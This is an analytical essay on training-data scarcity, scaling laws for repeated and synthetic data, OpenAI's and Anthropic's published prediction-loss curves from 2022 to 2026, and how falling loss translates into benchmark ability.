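Epoch AI estimated how much text the indexed web contains from three numbers. Google's index, which Epoch used as a proxy for the indexed web, holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Epoch's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty is about the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

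As a check, Epoch AI also estimated how much text people upload each year and added it up over the history of the internet. The total of 3,100 trillion tokens includes private messages and closed platforms, so it is only an upper bound.

Two adjustments turn the raw stock of text into a usable one. Much web text is too low in quality to help, and earlier experiments on filtering suggested that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can read the same text several times, and Villalobos and colleagues treated this repetition as equivalent to having three to five times as much data. The adjustments roughly cancel out. If a developer keeps 20% of the text and repetition multiplies its value by four, the 510 trillion tokens become about 410 trillion, close to the paper's figure of 400 trillion.

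The web's text was growing by at most 10% a year, while training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold. At that rate, training sets would take a little under four years to go from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion in 2028. The full model, which also allows for slower growth in compute, gave the same median year and a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text would reach that point about a year sooner.

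"Running out" here means that a single training run would use the entire stock. Later models could reuse the text, but developers could no longer improve their models by adding more of it. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect this to stop progress. They thought developers would probably overcome the shortage, and they examined several ways to do it.

Some of these options are unpromising. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but training on private messages would gravely violate privacy, and even this much text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. The remaining options are repeated text, synthetic text and other media.

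### What happens when a model rereads the same text

A model trained on the same text too many times starts to overfit, learning the particular passages instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. Its loss on held-out text then rises. The best-known scaling law for repeated data, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), accounts for diminishing returns from each pass but can't describe this rise.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to measure this damage. The models had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters and read between 50 million and 6 billion different tokens up to 16 times. The simplest version of the resulting law adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

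L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and P is a constant that measures how badly the model overfits. Repeating text shrinks the data penalty, as new text would, but also adds a second penalty that grows with each extra pass. This second penalty is greater for larger models and smaller collections of text. In the experiments, each extra pass did more damage than the one before, and a fuller version of the law includes this effect.

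Lovelace and colleagues then used their law to choose new training runs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. The new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both models, the larger one had a perplexity of 17.73 and the smaller one 20.44, so the larger model's loss was 0.14 lower.

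They also tested weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise text. Raising it to ten times the standard value reduced P by about 70%. The next table shows perplexities for models trained on 250 million unique tokens, each with the model size and number of passes that the law predicted to be best.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
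|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |

A lab that used the standard setting would see its model get slightly worse when it doubled the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and might well conclude that scaling had stopped working. With strong weight decay, the model keeps improving on the same text. But this setting raises the loss when the model trains on each text only once, so it would have been the wrong choice while text was plentiful.

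These were small models, and Lovelace and colleagues don't claim that their constants hold at the scale of leading labs.

### Getting more out of a fixed amount of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how low the loss can go with a fixed collection of text and unlimited compute. Their paper, *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards.

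They began with the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. This soon stopped working, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model doing worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The best loss they reached this way was about 3.75. They then tuned the weight decay for each model size and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.

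Ensembling lowered the loss further. The researchers trained several models on the same text, each from a different random starting point and with the text in a different order, then averaged their predictions. One explanation is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns, and different models learn different ones. As more models of 300 million parameters are added, the loss approaches 3.27. If the models also get larger, it approaches 3.17. The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

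The figure of 5.17 depends on extrapolating fitted curves to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. The advantage held in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but leading labs were using about 10,000 times as many in 2024.

Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model kept much of the gain. The team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of that text and the original data. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of its size.

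Kim and colleagues also found a benefit for mathematics when they continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2% of a single model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens.

If a fivefold gain carried over to the largest models, it would equal a little under two years of growth in training sets at 2.4 times a year. That is useful but limited, and it would take a great deal of extra compute. The fitted curves for all three approaches also level off at similar losses, between 1.89 and 1.96, as the amount of text increases. Better methods reached lower losses with the same text, but there is no sign that they lowered the level where the curves flatten.

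### Synthetic text, images and video

Models can generate large amounts of their own training text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose the rarer features of human writing, so that its text becomes more uniform over time. Mixing in human text reduces this problem.

The benefit of synthetic text is easier to explain when the text can be checked automatically. A program can run generated code or verify a calculation and discard the failures, so the remaining text is better than what the model usually writes. In 2024 the evidence for this was strongest in mathematics, programming and games, and Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether it would extend to ordinary language. Epoch estimated that generating enough good text for a large training run might take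 about as much compute as the run itself. It called that calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its range for 2030.

One result from Kim and colleagues is more surprising because it involves no checking. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, mixed that with the original text, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. The new model was better than the first and roughly matched the loss of 3.43 that ever larger single models would approach. The generated text can't have contained any facts about the world that were missing from the original. The second model probably combines the patterns it learns itself with those the first had learned, much as an ensemble does.

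Images and video add new information. Epoch estimated that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the stock. But Epoch's plausible range was 2 to 290 tokens, and even a correct conversion wouldn't show that training on video makes a model better at predicting text or solving problems.

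### How the projections have held up

In a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch projected training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP for 2030, half its 2024 figure. It expected such a run to need about 10 gigawatts, while its 2024 estimate was 6 gigawatts for twice the compute. Much of the difference is probably due to the assumed length of training runs. In 2024 Epoch expected runs to become three times as long, but by 2025 it thought they had settled at about two months. Without the longer runs, the 2024 calculation gives about 8 gigawatts for 10²⁹ FLOP.

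The expected date for running out of public text moved a little closer. According to the 2025 report, developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027, although Epoch's summary of the same report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says it will last until at least 2027. Since some leading labs don't publish the size of their training sets, outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have already run out. Epoch had also become more confident about synthetic data. It noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of practice for its R1 model.

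Training compute has kept roughly to the trend so far. In a list of findings published in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run on the list is for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from August 2024 would have led to only about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the middle of 2025 and would have reached Grok 4's level by the spring of 2026. There may be larger runs that have not been disclosed.

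Slower growth now seems likely. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data, argued that longer training runs had caused part of the fivefold growth. Companies don't want to wait more than a few months for a model, so she expected growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in 2025, training compute would reach between 5 × 10²⁸ and 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, below the 2024 projection but within a factor of four of it.

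Power has so far been less of an obstacle than the low end of Epoch's range implied. The 2024 report estimated that a single site could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, already had about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the largest site's power capacity doubles every ten months. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, from about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt has improved by about 40% a year, faster than the 28% a year that the 2024 report assumed.

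Chip supply is also growing within the projected range. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. The 2024 analysis assumed 30% to 100% more chips a year, each 44% faster, which implies growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year.

Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips, which can't continue indefinitely. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year and capacity grew 2.3-fold, that share would reach about 37% after four years, near the top of what Epoch thought one lab could own.

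Money may become the tightest limit on scaling. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and supporting infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to pay for further expansion partly from savings or outside funding. In its August case study of Anthropic, Epoch still judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

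## How prediction loss moved at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2026

In late 2024, the main complaint about larger training runs was that their results no longer justified them. That November, the news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's code name for its next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at writing code. Within days, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's hopes, and that Anthropic's largest planned model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was behind schedule.

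Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters the same month that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he predicted that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". That argument is about the supply of text, so it could be right even if every scaling law held.

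The heads of both companies disagreed that gains were slowing. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted that "there is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in an interview that scaling would probably continue.

Nobody in this exchange published a loss figure, and the press reports seldom made clear what had gone wrong. A lab might have measured a higher loss on a large model than its scaling law had forecast. Or the loss might have matched the forecast, but the people who tried the model were less impressed than they had expected. Only a loss above the forecast would count against the scaling law.

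OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it "a different kind of intelligence", but many users saw little reason to pay for it. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, it cost $75 per million input tokens, 15 times as much as GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 10 times as much. Lockwood calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". OpenAI stopped offering it to software developers that July.

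The team that trained GPT-4.5 insisted on judging it by loss and perplexity rather than by benchmarks of particular tasks, according to a summary of the team's public discussion by Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs. By that measure, GPT-4.5 was the best model OpenAI released before 2026.

### OpenAI's measurements

Outsiders learned this only on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5. He wanted AI companies to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, and offered the figures as a first step. Kaplan's reply for Anthropic two weeks later repeated several of these figures. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values to three decimal places.

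| OpenAI model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had much the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He says loss began improving again with GPT-5.3, and he puts GPT-5.5 at about the level of GPT-4.5. Raschka takes the same chart as support for his view that pretraining is not plateauing. That view fits 2026 well, but the slowdown reported in late 2024 was real. OpenAI's loss plateaued between 2023 and 2025, with the expensive GPT-4.5 as the only exception.

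OpenAI's methods may have improved even while its loss stayed flat. OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and GPT-4o at $5. Prices depend on more than costs, but a better method can make a model cheaper at the same loss, and a chart of loss won't show that. The nearly identical figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that these models share a base model or have very similar ones. If so, the flat stretch contains fewer separate pretraining runs than dots. Reinforcement learning made the three models differ much more in ability than in loss.

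GPT-4.5 is a more direct test because OpenAI did make it much larger. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said at its release that it had used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. With the original Chinchilla exponents, that increase removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. Nobody has published the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code, but it must be below 0.732, because a model has reached that. If the floor were 0.732, GPT-4 would have had 0.178 of avoidable loss, and removing 29% of it would give a forecast of about 0.858. GPT-4.5's actual loss was higher, at 0.876. A lower floor would make the shortfall bigger because there would be more avoidable loss to remove.

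So the people who found Orion disappointing may have been right even by its makers' preferred measure. But the calculation is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed the tenfold figure, exponents fitted to ordinary web text may not apply to code, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 2% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 2%, or 0.017, which is nearly all of the minimum shortfall.

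### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines, joined at February 2026, to OpenAI's figures. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Other reasonable fits give a ratio between four and ten.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the slow period. Its average rate of 0.022 a year includes a fall of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and o3, loss fell by only about 0.004 a year, which would make the later rate some 40 times as fast. When the earlier rate is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value, so "seven times faster" is a poor guide to how fast OpenAI is now moving. The later rate of 0.156 a year is more informative. It means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rises by about 17% a year.

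### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan therefore warns against comparing the heights of the two companies' curves. Their shapes can still be compared.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
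| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss was also flat at times. Three Sonnet models in a row had a loss of 0.279 while the press was reporting a slowdown. But this pause was shorter than OpenAI's and followed a substantial fall.

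Claude 1 and GPT-4 came out on the same day in March 2023, so we can compare the two companies' progress since then, without depending on the units, by measuring each as a share of its total reduction in prediction loss. By February 2025, Anthropic was 45% of the way from Claude 1's loss to Fable 5.2's. OpenAI's o3, two months later, was about 5% of the way from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Even GPT-4.5 was only about 23% of the way.

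METR added Anthropic's figures to its analysis in December. It found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept improving before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

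How much Anthropic's curve steepened depends on which models are counted. The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by between 0.02 and 0.03 a year, depending on the exact release dates, or at most about one and a half times as fast. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. METR's sevenfold figure for OpenAI covers only released models, and on that basis Anthropic's curve steepened much less than OpenAI's.

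### Could the break be an artefact?

O'Shei (2026) stresses in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a model's measured loss depends on its tokenizer, its vocabulary size and the test text. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and another with about twice the vocabulary from GPT-4o onwards. Mowshowitz relays the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this change.

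If the chart doesn't adjust for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, it probably understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a longer list of possible tokens usually splits the same code into fewer of them, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 in the new units, and the fall to GPT-4o's 0.904 would be respectable. The flat period would then begin in 2024 instead of 2023.

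The steep fall of 2026 is much harder to explain by a change of tokenizer. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without better prediction, a new tokenizer would have to split the code into 19% more tokens. OpenAI would have little reason to adopt such a tokenizer, because longer sequences make a model more expensive to run.

The size of the test set is another worry. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. In a hypothetical set of only 10,000 tokens, if the loss per token had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average loss would be 0.02. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.143, about seven times as large. The true error could be larger because tokens in the same file are related, but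 every model predicts the same tokens, so much of the error cancels when comparing two models' losses.

Chance is therefore an unlikely cause of the break, and a bias that grows over time is more plausible. If OpenAI's programmers wrote the test code recently, for instance, newer models will have trained on public code that uses the same libraries and conventions, while GPT-4 could not have. If AI models helped write the test code, later models from the same company may predict its style especially well. OpenAI could check both possibilities by splitting the test set by when each file was written and who or what wrote it.

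The way a company trains its models can also shift the figures. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) mentions that training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing ones, would make its ordinary next-token loss harder to interpret. Kaplan adds that a developer can raise the measured loss by changing how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of a run, without harming the model that reinforcement learning produces. These examples concern companies that might want their loss to look worse to stay within a limit, and no such limit existed when OpenAI trained these models. But if OpenAI made similar changes for ordinary technical reasons, some of the movement in the curve might not reflect how much the models learned.

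Anthropic's curve eases all of these worries somewhat, because it comes from a different company's models and a different test set, and Anthropic's unreleased models also improved faster in 2026. This suggests that prediction did start improving faster, but it doesn't support a figure as high as seven.

### A catch-up at OpenAI

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, thinks that mostly public information explains the break. By this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is within weeks of the point where METR's two lines meet.

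A company in this position would have accumulated research improvements that it had not yet used in a successful large run, and its data centres would have kept growing. Once its runs worked again, it could have used both within a few months. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and that the largest runs usually take three or four, which leaves time for at least one further step up in scale. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, though not certainly true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

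This explanation fits the differences between the companies well. Loss at OpenAI stayed flat for a long time and then fell steeply, while the trend bent less at Anthropic, which had not fallen behind in the same way. Larsen and colleagues describe the same mechanism when discussing agreed limits on loss, where a company that keeps improving its methods without using them can catch up quickly once the restriction ends.

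OpenAI may have done more than catch up with its earlier trend, though the evidence is not strong. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, extended to November 2026, gives a loss of about 0.85. A steeper line to GPT-4.5 from GPT-3.5, dated to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, gives about 0.79. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, below both. However, each line is based on only two models, and both use GPT-4.5, which came from the years when OpenAI's pretraining was supposedly in trouble.

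Future models will provide a better test. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. Its unreleased model doesn't show this slowdown yet. The model's loss of 0.732 is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a drop equal to about two months of progress at the rate METR measured.

### Better data and methods

Algorithmic progress might have become faster. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured where such progress came from in earlier years. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because comparing losses on one fixed text would have been unfair when the training texts differed.

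Better data cut the compute needed for the same results to a twelfth, and better models cut it to a little over a quarter. The two improvements hardly interacted, so together they made training about 44 times more compute-efficient over six years, or nearly twice as efficient each year.

OpenAI's curve covers only code, so its training data affects how the curve should be read. Training on more or better code usually makes a model better at predicting code. Raschka gives choosing how much code to put in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to increase or improve their code data, since programming had become one of the main uses of their models. If OpenAI did so in 2026, its loss on other kinds of text may have fallen much less. Publishing the loss on one collection of ordinary prose would largely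 settle the question.

Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for the largest models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also think that compute savings understate the value of better model designs, which mainly made large training runs possible. As models grow, training adjustments can become uncontrollably large or vanish, and memory can run out. OpenAI had such problems with GPT-4.5. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying the team could not have trained it with GPT-4's software.

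If OpenAI's engineers learned in 2025 how to keep a very large run stable, that was both a catch-up for the company and a technical advance. But it seems unlikely that methods across the industry suddenly began to improve seven times as fast. Researchers move between the companies and read many of the same papers, so a general advance on that scale should have shown up more clearly at Anthropic.

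### Research done with AI

By 2026 the companies were using their own models to write code and run experiments, which may have sped up their research. The most detailed evidence comes from a report on Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding was that the abilities of Anthropic's models had grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

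According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. But dprkay lists several other alternative explanations, such as hiring more researchers, and points out that the error bars are very wide.

A more specific objection, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), is that Anthropic's speedup may come from large-scale reinforcement learning, with AI-assisted research adding little. The rate at which models' abilities grow has roughly doubled once at each company so far. OpenAI's doubling came in 2024, about a year before Anthropic's, when coding assistants were still too weak to be the reason, and most people credit the introduction of reasoning models.

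All of this evidence is about models' ability after post-training. Reinforcement learning barely changes pretraining loss, so nostalgebraist's explanation can't account for a break in the loss curve. METR's estimate doesn't directly measure such a break.

The timing makes it less likely that AI assistance caused OpenAI's break. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in results. If so, models released in February or March 2026 rest on research from autumn 2025 or earlier, and Brockman's remark about Spud implies that much of that research was up to two years old. AI systems were less useful to researchers then than they are now.

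AI assistance could more easily explain why the loss kept falling through the rest of 2026. Its likely size also fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Research running 1.7 times as fast is consistent with Anthropic's loss curve, which became somewhere between slightly steeper and twice as steep. OpenAI's factor of seven requires another cause that applied mainly to OpenAI, and the catch-up is the best candidate. Most of the break probably comes from resumed scaling and delayed research at OpenAI, with additional gains from better data and some help from AI. This judgement rests on circumstantial evidence, and OpenAI could overturn it by publishing the compute used for each of its base models.

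### Why a chart against dates cannot test a scaling law

Scaling laws don't include dates, so a company could follow one exactly and still produce a curve shaped like OpenAI's by holding its training compute constant for three years and then raising it steeply. If the law stopped holding, a company could still produce a reassuringly smooth curve by spending more each year to compensate.

The missing compute figures matter a lot for OpenAI. The next table shows how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to get from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 if its methods had not improved. The table assumes the original Chinchilla exponents, under which a hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss, and uses three invented values for the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code.

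| Assumed irreducible loss | Avoidable loss, GPT-4o | Avoidable loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 18 times |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 3,000 times |

The two models are two and a half years apart, so at the industry's usual growth of about fivefold a year, compute would have increased about 56 times. If the floor is 0.5, ordinary scaling could more than explain the fall in loss, and the question would be why the loss had not fallen sooner. If the floor is 0.7, scaling could explain only part of the fall, and OpenAI must have found much better methods. OpenAI has not released the floor or the compute it used, so it is unclear whether the 2026 break confirms the old scaling law or shows that OpenAI has surpassed it.

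The dates are also imprecise, because companies release models at different intervals after training them. In August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, lower than the 0.243 of Opus 5.5, which it released in September. A delay of a few months matters more for the steep part of OpenAI's curve, which covers only nine months, than for the full four years. If OpenAI shortened the wait between training and release during those nine months, its loss would appear to fall faster than it actually did.

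Loss can also level off because a company chooses to delay training. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. If Anthropic's loss stays level in early 2027, the delay will be part of the reason.

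## How lower prediction loss turns into ability

Prediction loss on OpenAI's own code fell by 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. That figure is of little use to someone who wants a program written unless they also know which tasks the newer model completes and the older one fails. A small fall in loss can greatly improve performance on such tasks or leave it unchanged.

### How small gains add up over a long task

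Suppose a model attempts a task that takes 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and errors at different steps are independent. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰⁰. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the chance of completing the task from about 13% to about 37%.

In the next table, each row has half the error rate of the row above. The last column gives the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

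| Chance of each correct step | Loss per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.041 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 13% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 61% | 138 |
| 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 78% | 277 |

The drop in loss shrinks down the table, from 0.021 to 0.0025. Success on the 100-step task rises by about 11 points, then 23, 24 and 17, following an S-shaped curve. The task length doubles with each row. The same model's progress therefore appears to fade when measured by loss but grows exponentially when measured by task length.

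Real models can often correct their own mistakes, so they do better on long tasks than this calculation implies. But the S shape doesn't depend on the exact assumptions. Scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, can only range from 0% to 100%, and the questions vary in difficulty. The score is low while a model is weak and fails almost all the questions, rises fastest when its ability is close to the difficulty of most of them, and levels off once it passes almost all.

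### Why the average can hide the tokens that matter

In a 1,000-token program, most tokens are routine, such as brackets, repeated variable names and standard phrases. Suppose ten tokens determine whether the program works, and a model's chance of getting each of them right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35%. The loss on each of those ten tokens falls by 0.59, but they are only 1% of the program, so the average loss falls by 0.006. That is less than a tenth of the drop the original Chinchilla law predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

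A model could lower its average loss by 0.006 by getting slightly better at guessing how a programmer lays out comments. Its programs would fail as often as before, but the loss would fall by the same amount as if it had improved at predicting the code that makes programs work. The ability gained from a lower loss therefore depends on which tokens the model predicts better, and companies publish only the average.

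### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models scored at chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities really appeared this way, a smooth loss curve would not help predict what the next model could do.

In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring caused most of these jumps in ability. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One marks an answer right only if it matches the reference exactly, and the other gives credit only when the model rates the correct option highest.

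Adding two four-digit numbers can give a five-digit answer. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting all five right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic like this. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the models improved steadily rather than suddenly. With more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were sometimes right.

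This undermines the idea that something changes abruptly inside the model. The jumps still matter, because an accountant, for example, needs the whole sum to be right. The explanation also may not cover every case. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities improve only once a model's loss falls below a threshold.

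### Whether small models can forecast the scores of large ones

If underlying ability improves smoothly, researchers should be able to forecast a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this in 2024, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, using eleven kinds of model that covered five orders of magnitude of training compute. He forecast scores for models with ten times the compute of those he fitted. His forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so a broad score is easier to forecast than any one skill.

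Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reexamined published results on 46 tasks and found that only 39% improved in the regular way a scaling law requires. On others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, fluctuated or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless choices, such as the text used to measure loss, could change the pattern completely.

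Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, found much more order. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is first corrected for guessing. With four options, guessing alone would give 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

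This formula gives an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q, so a model that starts at 13% would rise to 37%, then 61%, then 78% with each tenfold increase. These figures match those from the 100-step task because halving the error rate per step also halves −ln Q. A steady fall in errors could therefore explain the law, although Krajewski and colleagues leave its cause open.

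They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to forecast runs up to 6.7 times as large. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

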